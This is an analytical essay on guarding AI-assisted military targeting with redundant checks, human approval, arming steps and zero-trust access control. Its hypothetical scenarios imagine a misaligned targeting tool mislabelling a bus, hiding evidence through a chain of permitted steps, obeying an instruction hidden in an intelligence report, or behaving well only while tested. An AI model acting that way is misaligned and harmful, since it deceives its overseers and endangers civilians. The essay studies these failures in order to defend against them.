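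When β is 0.2, a little shirking is enough to cancel out the benefit of a third check. Suppose adding it makes every reviewer slightly less careful, so that each check passes 7% of unsound orders instead of 5%. Then 1.42% of unsound orders get past all three checks, compared with 1.16% for the original two. Reviewers can become less careful even if nobody trusts the software too much, because each only has to expect the others to be careful.

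The second is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they believe a backup will protect them. Sagan interprets the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 this way. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals called O-rings. The night before the launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Thiokol, worried that the cold would stop the main seal from working. Four senior managers supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold affected both seals, and the shuttle exploded.

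Others explain the decision differently. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan pointed to rules that had made growing risks seem normal. These explanations can overlap, but whichever mattered most, the managers relied on the second seal as a backup even though the same cause could make both seals fail. A commander could make the same mistake by accepting a strike close to a crowded road because three checks had approved it, when the same AI had advised all three.

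Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts Sagan's warning but doubts that it justifies keeping guard forces small. He notes that nobody has published data on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, each guard starts at 75% effectiveness, and every additional guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead multiplies his colleagues' effectiveness by 0.85, the force becomes much more effective and never collapses. A larger force can also enforce a two-person rule, which a small one may lack the staff to do.

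Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a guard force using Sagan's hypotheses. In the simulation, common-mode errors made adding guards backfire, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself but left the system more vulnerable to common-mode errors. Because the simulation is built on Sagan's assumptions, it can show that they lead to his conclusion, but not that real guards behave this way. Bunn suggests testing real guards with mock attacks. Militaries could similarly slip false targets into exercises and compare how many get past two reviewers with how many get past three.

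### One platform and several suppliers

The Pentagon is losing some variety as Maven replaces older systems, but it is also adding AI suppliers. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after awarding a similar one to OpenAI. Even without Anthropic, it has several suppliers to choose from.

The two policies affect different parts of the command chain. Several AI contracts could give commanders a choice of model, while Maven increasingly determines what data reaches the model and its users. If two companies' models use Maven's merged picture of the battlefield, an error in the merging can cause errors in both models' output.

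A single platform is easier to update and defend than ten, and old systems that could not exchange data caused mistakes of their own. The old systems may also have drawn on the same sensors, so they were not necessarily independent. But an analyst who had two of them could notice when they disagreed. Before switching off an old system, the department could check how often it had helped catch an error in another system.

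Having contracts with several AI companies also doesn't mean that more than one model assesses each target. If one command uses Google's model and another uses OpenAI's, each strike still depends on one company. The contracts do make suppliers easier to replace, and they keep one faulty model from affecting every command. For a cross-check, the squadron would need two suppliers' models to assess the same vehicle, without either receiving the other's answer.

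How much this would help is uncertain. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested code from 12 models on 224 problems. Mixing models worked better than using one model repeatedly, but no combination beat the best single model. The gain from voting was less than half what it would have been if the models had failed independently. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, so telling a second copy of the squadron's model to act as a sceptic would probably add little.

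*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also warns that suppliers train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying models, so agencies should measure independence, and do so again after every update.

The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they will make different mistakes. Among the 71 models Kim and colleagues studied, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process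 Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also concludes that counting companies or model families can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

Using two suppliers is a better defence against sabotage than against honest error. A flaw planted at one company affects only that company's model, and the other model may still flag the resulting order. A saboteur would have to corrupt both companies, or the public data that both train on, to get the order past both models. But the squadron now depends on two companies, so an enemy has two chances to corrupt one of them, which could be enough to block strikes or leak plans.

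### Separate sensors and a check without AI

If an error comes from the data, a second sensor can help more than a second model. A tarpaulin and a length of pipe might make a bus look like a rocket launcher on video, but a radar image or a photo from the ground could still show that it is a bus. An enemy would need a decoy that fooled both kinds of sensor. American nuclear warning uses the same principle when it compares satellite data with radar data.

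The second sensor's data has to reach the person who uses it without being merged with the first's, since merged data would give the squadron only one check. The second sensor may be unavailable, or its data may arrive after the launcher has moved. In that case the commander should know that he has only one source, even if two models have approved it.

A check made without AI does not rely on the shared model. If its mistakes differ from those of the AI-advised checks, it can reduce failures more than another AI-advised check that is more accurate. Suppose two AI-advised checks have a β of 0.2 and together pass 1.16% of unsound orders. Adding a third AI-advised check would lower this to 1.01%. Adding instead a person who works independently would lower it to 0.58% if that person misses half of all unsound orders, and to about 0.12% if they miss 10%.

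People can also make the same mistakes as one another, as some of the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, and a vehicle that is hard for software to identify may be hard for an analyst too. Research by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that people differ from one another more than models do on creative tasks, but those tasks are very different from identifying vehicles.

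Human judgement can be better than a model's as well as different from it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a community of human forecasters had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better) of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it sets the combined forecast of many people against single models. Newer models may also do better. The paper also warns that the human advantage depends on forecasters staying independent and keeping their expertise, which could change as they use AI more.

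The same could happen to the squadron's analyst if he starts from a summary or a clip that a tool has chosen. He needs the raw video and a place to record his conclusion where the squadron's tools cannot read it in advance.

A targeting cell that receives hundreds of recommendations an hour could not check them all this way, but it could reserve the analyst for targets near people and a random sample of the rest. If the cell paused similar strikes while somebody investigated, the sample could reveal a fault that all the AI-advised checks had missed, though it would not stop every bad strike.

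## Human approval and physical arming steps

An analyst who works from raw video can judge whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. A strike by the hypothetical drone squadron also needs someone to order the attack and someone to arm the missile. An AI that gets past one of these people may still be stopped by the others.

### Approving, releasing and arming

Approving a target means judging that the squadron may attack a particular vehicle. The judgement draws on intelligence and law, and it can come hours or days before the strike. Consenting to release means letting a particular weapon go at a particular moment. This requires a current view of the target, because a bus may have stopped beside it since the approval. An arming step is a physical or procedural act that must happen before a weapon can fire or detonate, such as pulling the missile's safety pin. The ground crew has to know the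 missile well to do this but may know nothing about the target.

In the squadron, the commander's smart card serves as both approval and consent, because nobody has to confirm the strike after take-off. If a pilot watched live video and had to press a release button, that would be a separate consent step.

The phrase "human in the loop" hides these differences. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects that the phrase sets no threshold for how much the human must contribute, and that whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering, but is only supervising if the process is keeping a safe distance. If the loop is drawn broadly enough, the crew member who pulls the pin is in the loop for a strike on a target he has never seen.

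### The case for physical steps

Software cannot load a missile onto a drone or pull out its safety pin. An AI that held every key in the squadron and could imitate every officer would still need people to do this, and a larger attack would need more people.

Suppose a crew of four takes 20 minutes to load and arm one drone. To launch 90 drones within an hour, a base would need 30 crews, or 120 people. An AI can alter 90 mission files almost as easily as one, but finding 120 people to help is harder than finding four. All the crew members can see that the base is arming far more drones than usual, and any of them can ask why. They can also put the safety pins back if someone cancels the order before take-off.

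Requiring many people to arm the drones helps less if the task sheets mislead all of them. If the sheets describe the start of a war that everyone expects, 120 people may arm the drones without suspicion, much as the crews at Minot moved nuclear warheads without realizing it.

Militaries can also remove the manual arming step. If a manufacturer replaces the pin with an electronic switch that the control station can operate, the crew avoids a dangerous job, but software can then arm the weapon. Other weapons never needed a person to arm them by hand shortly before use. Air defence missiles can sit loaded in their launchers for weeks, and cyber weapons have no physical arming step.

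### Weapons that choose a target after launch

A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until its sensors find a target, then dives on it. An April 2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, lists these munitions among weapons that can select and attack targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot. Militaries have used such weapons for decades.

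Suppose a squadron launches a loitering munition at six in the morning. The ground crew pulls the pin, and within a minute the fuze has registered the launch and the required distance. At eight, the munition's software classifies a vehicle as a rocket launcher and attacks it. The pin and the fuze both worked, but neither could prevent an attack after the first minute. The commander had approved a search area and a type of target, but nobody had approved the attack on that particular vehicle.

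The pins still limit the damage, since a munition that explodes can attack only once, but they don't affect what it attacks. DiNapoli cites the view of Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, that a human who gives only the initial order is out of the loop.

The squadron could require new approval by radio before the munition dives. But an enemy may jam the radio, and ARI considers lost communications the strongest operational argument for autonomous weapons. It adds that the risk of a mistaken attack is also highest when communications are lost, because nobody can recall the weapon. A munition that aborted its attack when it received no answer would be safer, but some launchers would escape.

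Tighter search limits help even without a radio. Suppose the commander cuts the munition's search from 100 square kilometres for two hours to one square kilometre for ten minutes. The area shrinks by a factor of 100 and the time by a factor of 12, so if traffic is evenly spread, the munition has 1,200 times less opportunity to mistake a passing vehicle for a launcher. The commander can also inspect one square kilometre himself shortly before launch. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, reflects similar reasoning. Under the directive, such weapons should complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or consult the operator.

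### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The two American Patriot shootings of 2003 show how an arming step can fail even when a person performs it. In the first, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the invasion of Iraq. ARI, drawing on a study by John Hawley, reports that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human act, which in effect added an arming step.

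Soon afterwards, a tactical director who supervised several units ordered their launchers to "ready", intending only to arm them. The order also served as consent to fire, because the system engaged automatically in that state, and it shot down an American Navy jet. According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the system would engage automatically or forgot in the heat of the moment.

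Three people died in the two shootings. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures. The systems that track aircraft and tell friend from foe made errors, and the units' established practice favoured the automated settings. A squadron can check its own procedures for the same fault by asking what the equipment would do if no one intervened. If it would fire, arming it is the last point at which a human consents to the shot.

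Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. When an approver overrules the software, the reliability of his decision therefore depends on the evidence he uses instead.

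### Seventy-two seconds per target

The approver also needs time to look at that evidence. If 20 reviewers equally shared the 1,000 recommendations an hour that Maven can reportedly produce, each would have

20 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 72 seconds

for each recommendation. The two figures come from different settings. The 1,000 is what the platform can produce, while 20 is the size of a targeting cell in Army exercises, so the result does not describe how anyone actually reviews targets.

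In this illustration, each reviewer sees 50 recommendations an hour. If one in 1,000 is unsound, a reviewer sees an unsound one about every 20 hours, which makes it hard to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the software may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for a reviewer to catch.

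The reviewers could divide their time unevenly. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each of 45 easy cases an hour would have nine minutes for each of the other five. This is sensible as long as someone can tell which cases are easy. If the AI sorts them, a bus that it has confidently mislabelled as a launcher will get only 20 seconds of review.

A reviewer's information may also become less independent. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involved in preparing or distributing it. If a reviewer receives such a report alongside a recommendation from the same platform, the report may not provide an independent check on the recommendation.

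Public evidence about approval times is thin and disputed. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers had approved recommendations from Lavender, a targeting database, after very short reviews, and later accounts put the time at 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds-long reviews was probably wrong, and they attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted.

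ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. It argues that people understand very little of a situation in under three seconds and gain little from more than about seven. But part of its evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who can see the road. ARI also concedes that human control means little when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot cases. Five seconds would prevent instant approval but would not give the squadron's intelligence officer time to telephone an observer near the target.

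### Experiments on following machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested it in a simulated drone campaign in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

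The robot described itself as fallible, and its advice was random. When it disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory experiment reversed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 people in an online version did so 67% of the time. Accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72% on the first answer to 54% after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. A plain machine that displayed its advice as text was almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

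Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not model military procedure. Participants could not check their answers because the symbol was gone, and they were not a military sample. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so some of the deference may be what people would show any partner who disagreed with them.

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

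In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, a guide to the aircraft was enough to determine the answer. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of the rounds with an AI adviser, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. But the AI was right in about half of those rounds. In the rounds where its advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

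These rates are far below those of Holbrook and colleagues, partly because the teams counted differently. Holbrook's rates cover only disagreements, while Kahn's include rounds in which a person had already made the same mistake as the AI. Kahn's participants could also compare the aircraft with the guide, while Holbrook's had only their memory. The lower rates are consistent with the idea that reviewers defer less when they have their own evidence, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

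A human approver may still miss an AI's error with the evidence on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings from a supposed AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%, although they all had the image and the training to read it. Only ten correct ratings preceded the errors, whereas a planning tool with a hidden aim might behave well for years.

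Other studies are more reassuring. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions by military personnel, participants often doubted a robot's moral judgement, and none mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people may resist a machine's ethics and still accept its claim that a vehicle is a launcher, and those who defer without noticing would not mention it. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested how well people detected undersea threats with automatic cues. Participants relied on the cues to a reasonable degree, even when tired. However, the cues did not improve their results when they were alert, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

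Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. The squadron's officer would make such an error by looking only at what the targeting tool had marked and missing an unmarked school beside the target.

### Training and screen design

Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results, since West Point teaches all of them to work with AI. They also knew more about AI than the public and scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with the public's 52%. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for these advantages, but they do not claim to have proved its cause.

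The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. For the public, this made almost no difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it would also give more influence to an AI that behaves well only during tests.

A little training may also do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey, people with the least AI background had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. These are not error rates, since people could switch to a right answer or a wrong one. The top of the scale is also poorly tested, because few people had that much background and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. Still, a military that gives its officers a one-day introduction to AI should check whether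 they defer to AI more afterwards.

Warnings take little effort and seem to help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments with a biased AI that classified tissue samples. People who received a warning took on less of its bias. Earlier work by Vicente and Matute found that people can keep making an AI's mistakes after its advice stops, so the analysts might keep making the targeting tool's errors for a while after the squadron switches it off. Warnings also have limits, since the robot in Holbrook's experiments said that it could be wrong.

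Some experimental evidence supports having the intelligence officer write down what he sees before he opens the AI's draft. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that deciding first helped trainee teachers in a randomised experiment. But Holbrook's participants and those in the aircraft experiments also gave an answer first, and many then abandoned it. A first answer may be more useful as a record. The squadron's software could lock the intelligence officer's original identification and send every later change to a colleague who has not seen the AI's advice. If the AI talked the officer out of a correct answer, the change would then bring the case to the colleague's attention.

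Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people wait and think before the AI's advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. In a strike cell, any delay may give the launcher time to drive away.

### Freedom to refuse

An officer may approve a strike he doubts if refusing is difficult, even when he has good evidence and plenty of time. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a target that an allied country's AI has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. He has never met the analysts behind the recommendation, and his legal adviser has 30 seconds to speak. He asks whether the Australians are working to their own standard or the ally's, then authorises the strike. It goes as planned, but he thinks about it for six months.

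The article proposes procedures that a unit could try in an exercise. A second authority would have to approve riskier strikes. The legal adviser would ask whether the unit's own evidence, apart from the AI's, shows that the target is lawful. The adviser would also ask what the commander would ask if he had ten more seconds. The article also reminds commanders that they can say no.

Whether officers feel able to withhold approval depends partly on what happens when the time to decide runs out. If the software treats silence as consent, an overloaded officer will approve strikes he hasn't finished reviewing. If it treats silence as refusal, he will delay the squadron's work and may have to explain himself to a commander who measures success in strikes per hour. Treating silence as refusal is safer for people in the target area, but the policy will last only if commanders don't punish officers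 for the delays.

Kahn and colleagues point out that orders can cause the same errors as automation bias. If standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, an officer may follow the algorithm even if he does not overestimate its accuracy himself. Better training for him would not prevent the error, because the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure.

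### What the law asks of human judgement

American policy leaves much about human approval to commanders. Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this standard if it makes judgement possible, and the directive sets no minimum for how much time or independent information commanders and operators must have. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development.

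Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is semi-autonomous if a person selects the targets. A missile aimed at a vehicle that Maven proposed and an officer approved is therefore semi-autonomous, the less restricted category, no matter how briefly the officer looked. The update ordered in June 2026 could change these definitions.

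According to Tom's Hardware, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 declares targeting and launch authorisation to be "inherently governmental" functions. It also requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to Congress. In American procurement law, "inherently governmental" usually describes work that officials must do themselves rather than contract out. On that reading, the act would stop a Palantir employee from authorising a launch, but it would not limit how much an official could rely on Palantir's software.

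The Pentagon's leaders have pushed for speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo treated testing requirements as possible "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would forbid the department to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation. The bill would restrict the loitering munition over the valley much more than the strikes approved by the officer with 72 seconds, because he authorises each one.

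American allies use similar language. The Cove reports that Britain refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO to appropriate judgement and care. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt that standard for targeting and argues that the department already applies it in effect, though disjointedly. The word "meaningful" would not settle whether 72 seconds with the AI's own video clip is enough. An inspector could learn more from the squadron's computer logs, which can record what evidence an officer opened, how long he looked at it and how often he refused.

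## Zero-trust architecture and a trusted automated component

An officer with 72 seconds per target has no time to check which files the targeting tool has opened, but a computer can check every one. Zero trust is a network design that checks every access request, regardless of where it comes from or whether earlier requests were approved. Because these checks apply to legitimate accounts as well as outsiders, zero trust comes closer than most anti-hijack safeguards to guarding against an AI insider.

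Older networks put most of their protection at the outer edge, so an intruder who gets past it can move from one computer to the next. *Zero Trust Architecture* by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), the standard description of the newer design, compares a trusted zone to an airport terminal, where everyone past a single checkpoint counts as trusted. Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside and puts a checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting.

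NIST described zero-trust architecture in Special Publication 800-207. The publication covers civilian unclassified systems, but the NSA drew on it for its guidelines to the Pentagon's zero-trust programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Publishes New Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines*. The rules apply to programs as well as people. Each account gets only the access it needs for its task (least privilege), so a tool that has to read video should not be able to delete it.

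### One request by the targeting tool

Three components handle each request. A policy enforcement point is a gate in front of a resource, such as a video archive. The policy engine decides whether the gate should open, and the policy administrator carries out the decision. The three components exchange commands on a control plane, which ordinary programs cannot reach directly. Those programs send their traffic over a separate data plane.

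At 5:40 in the morning, the hypothetical squadron's targeting tool requests last night's video of the valley:

1. The gate holds the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The engine checks the tool's credential and the condition of the server it runs on, including whether anyone has altered the software.
3. The engine compares the request with the squadron's policy, which lets this tool read valley video during a mission.
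4. The engine approves the request and logs its decision. The administrator creates a credential for this session and opens a path through the gate.
5. The administrator closes the path when the tool has finished or the time limit expires. If the tool then needs radar images, it has to make a new request.

Engineers call the engine's method of deciding a trust algorithm. One kind requires a request to meet every condition on a list. Another calculates a score and compares it with a threshold. An invented example is

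*S* = 0.4*c* + 0.3*d* + 0.3*h*,

where *c* is the confidence in the credential, *d* is the condition of the server and *h* is how closely the request resembles the tool's past requests. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.8. A valid credential, a healthy server and a fairly typical request (*h* = 0.9) give a score of 0.97, so the tool gets its video. A request for ten times as much video at three in the morning might have an *h* of 0.2. That lowers the score to 0.76, and the engine refuses. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the vehicle in the video is a rocket launcher.

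### A request for the duty roster

Suppose the targeting tool requests the ground crew's duty roster. The policy does not list the roster as something the tool may read, so the policy engine refuses. It would refuse whether the request came from a programming mistake, a thief using the tool's credential, or a misaligned AI looking for a particular officer's shifts. If the squadron's network has 200 resources and the tool needs four, the tool cannot reach the other 196, and nobody has to prove that it is honest.

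The Pentagon wants zero trust largely to minimise an adversary's ability to move through the network. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms* quotes Randy Resnick, the director of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, describing this as the aim.

The protection lasts only while the permissions stay narrow. Rose and colleagues expect a new system to refuse some valid requests until administrators have adjusted its rules. A squadron that loses its video mid-mission to such a refusal may be tempted to give the tool access to everything, which would stop the refusals but also remove the protection.

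### A misleading target ranking

Suppose the tool reads only the video it may read, but labels a bus "rocket launcher" and puts it at the top of the target list. The engine approves the request because writing to that list is the tool's job, the credential is valid, the server is in good condition and the request looks like thousands before it. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious human insider may likewise still be able to use whatever the account has permission to use.

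The harm is even harder to notice when it is spread over several steps. The tool might read a clip of passengers boarding the bus, rank the bus first, and move the clip to long-term storage under a routine rule. It has permission for each step, but together the steps hide the best evidence from the intelligence officer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, lists harm from a combination of authorised actions as one feature that distinguishes attacks on agents from attacks on simpler language models.

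Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), indicated in November 2026 that the Pentagon needs no separate defences against commercial AI models that go rogue. He reasoned that the same defences keep such a system out whether or not anyone intended the attack (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). This is a fair point about a model that is trying to break in, but the squadron has already given its targeting tool access.

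### A change to the policy

Someone could also ask to change the policy itself, for example by adding the key server to the resources the targeting tool may use. The engine refuses this request if it comes from the tool, whose account has no right to edit the policy, but accepts it from an AI agent that administers the network and may change permissions alone. The engine will then approve the tool's requests to the key server because they comply with the new policy. If the squadron requires two outside people to approve such changes, the change doesn't take effect until both have read and approved the request.

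Rose and colleagues list this danger first among the threats to zero trust. An administrator who can configure the policy engine can make unapproved changes or mistakes, so Rose and colleagues want every change logged and open to audit. A log helps investigators, but if the squadron reviews it only on Fridays, a bad change made on Monday could affect four days of strikes.

AI is moving closer to this job. Stanton told a conference that the department must automate configuration changes to keep pace with attackers who use AI, but warned that it must simplify its networks first because a single change can have serious knock-on effects. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an AI tool that speeds up the Army's move to zero trust. Speed helps against an intruder who can do damage in minutes. The squadron could keep much of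 that speed by letting an agent remove permissions on its own but not add them, though a faulty agent could then lock out people who need access.

Attackers may also bypass the approval process. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a reported breach of Cloud One, an Air Force computing platform built on zero trust. According to one source, the intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane. The Pentagon has not confirmed this. The platform handles pay, personnel, logistics and maintenance, and the article does not connect it with weapons.

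### The confused deputy

Somebody can also trick a program into misusing its authority. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes a "nearly true" case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file for debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held both its statistics and the company's billing records.

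One user named the billing file as the place for his notes. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the notes replaced the billing records. The compiler was working with both the user's rights and its own, and it had no way to specify which applied to which file.

Hardy proposes using capabilities, tokens that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would have had to supply a token for the file he wanted the compiler to write, and he had none for the billing records. An access list, which records what each program may do, does not tie a request to the requester's rights in this way. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches are fundamentally different.

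The targeting tool could become a confused deputy too. Suppose a clerk in another unit may submit intelligence reports but may not nominate targets. In one report, he hides an instruction for any software that reads it to put a certain vehicle at the top of the target list. If the tool obeys, the policy engine receives a valid request from the tool's account. A capability system would help if the tool had to use the clerk's rights whenever it acted on the clerk's text. But the tool would have to keep track of whose text it was acting on. That is harder for a language model than for a compiler, because orders and reports both reach the model as text.

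Capabilities would not stop an AI that chooses to misuse a right it has been given. An AI with the right to rank vehicles could falsely rank a bus first, although capabilities would still keep it away from other files.

Both problems can occur together. A planning tool that is not allowed to nominate targets could write a report that leads the targeting tool to nominate one. The policy engine might detect no violation in either program's requests.

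### Identities for AI agents

If the targeting tool logs in with the intelligence officer's account, the log cannot show which of them ranked the bus. An account of its own lets the squadron restrict or suspend the tool without locking out the officer. When the tool acts for someone else, the system can also limit it to actions that both have permission to take:

allowed actions = *P*(tool) ∩ *P*(requester),

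where *P* is a set of permissions and ∩ means the overlap between two sets. The tool may write to the target list but the clerk may not, so his hidden instruction fails if the system correctly traces the request to him. The rule does not stop a misleading ranking that the tool produces for the commander, since both have permission.

In 2020, Rose and colleagues wrote that it was unresolved how AI and other software agents should prove their identity when they manage a zero-trust network. They warned that an agent might need only a stored key, while a human administrator would need several proofs of identity. Anyone who copied that key could impersonate the agent.

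The NSA's newer guidance series opens with the *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) and a document on the "Discovery Phase", which helps organisations find out what data, applications and services they have and who can use them, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Unveils Zero Trust Implementation Guidance*. This inventory will be a large job for the Pentagon, given the number of agents its staff have built on GenAI.mil.

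Later guidelines in the series call for continuous checks on users, devices and applications. An AI agent does not fit neatly into these categories, because it is an application that acts for a user and chooses some of its own steps. An administrator who treats it as an ordinary application may give it one fixed set of permissions for every task. Under least privilege, it would have fewer permissions when summarising a report than when nominating a target.

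The department is still building the systems that would hold these identities. In November 2026, DISA was looking for a company to build a prototype for managing identities and access, which it called the "critical first layer" of its zero-trust design (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*).

### What careful rules can do

Defenders of zero trust can answer that the bus reached the top of the list because the squadron's policy was too loose. A stricter policy could let the targeting tool nominate only launchers and radars in the valley, and only between five and nine in the morning. It could also cap nominations at 20 an hour and require fresh approval from the commander and a lawyer for anything within 300 metres of a known school.

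With the cap at 20 targets an hour, two separate five-minute reviews of each target would take 200 minutes of work per hour, which four people can manage. At 1,000 targets an hour, the same reviews would need 167 people. If the tool went wrong for all four hours, it could nominate at most 80 vehicles instead of 4,000. But the squadron would miss some real launchers on a busy morning.

The policy engine can also look for unusual behaviour. In an example from Rose and colleagues, an employee in a personnel office who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly opens more than 100, and the system sends an alert. The NSA's guidelines recommend a similar approach. In ITPro's *What security teams need to know about the NSA's new zero trust*, Brian Soby, a co-founder of the security company AppOmni, praises the guidelines' focus on what an account does after login, because he thinks attacks now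 succeed at that stage. His argument applies well to the targeting tool, whose login is always genuine.

Someone then has to check the alerts. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 nominations a day, one of them unsound, and the monitor flags 90% of unsound nominations and 2% of sound ones. The monitor would raise an average of about 20 false alerts and 0.9 real ones a day, so about one alert in 23 would be real. Carefully checking the 21 or so flagged nominations is still much easier than checking all 1,000. Matt McDougall, an Army technical adviser, told Federal News Network in *Ensuring seamless access in contested environments with zero trust* (2026) that people have to validate what such systems find, because they know the context.

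### What the rules cannot check

A rule can enforce only what somebody has written down and the system can observe. The squadron's rules differ a good deal in this respect:

| Rule | What the system compares | Can a misaligned tool get round it? |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Coordinates and a map | No, if the missile flies to those coordinates |
| Time | The request and the server's clock | No, if the tool cannot change the clock |
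| Rate | Number of nominations | No, if the tool has only one account |
| Target class | The label and a list of permitted targets | Yes, because the tool writes the label |
| Fresh approval | The approver's signature | Yes, if the approver relies on the tool's evidence |

The rule on target class is the weakest, although it looks the most useful for protecting a bus, because the system permits attacks on launchers and the tool has labeled the bus a launcher. A separate sensor could supply a second label, but this would add some delay. No sensor could fully check a rule that every target must serve the commander's intent, because part of that intent may never have been written down.

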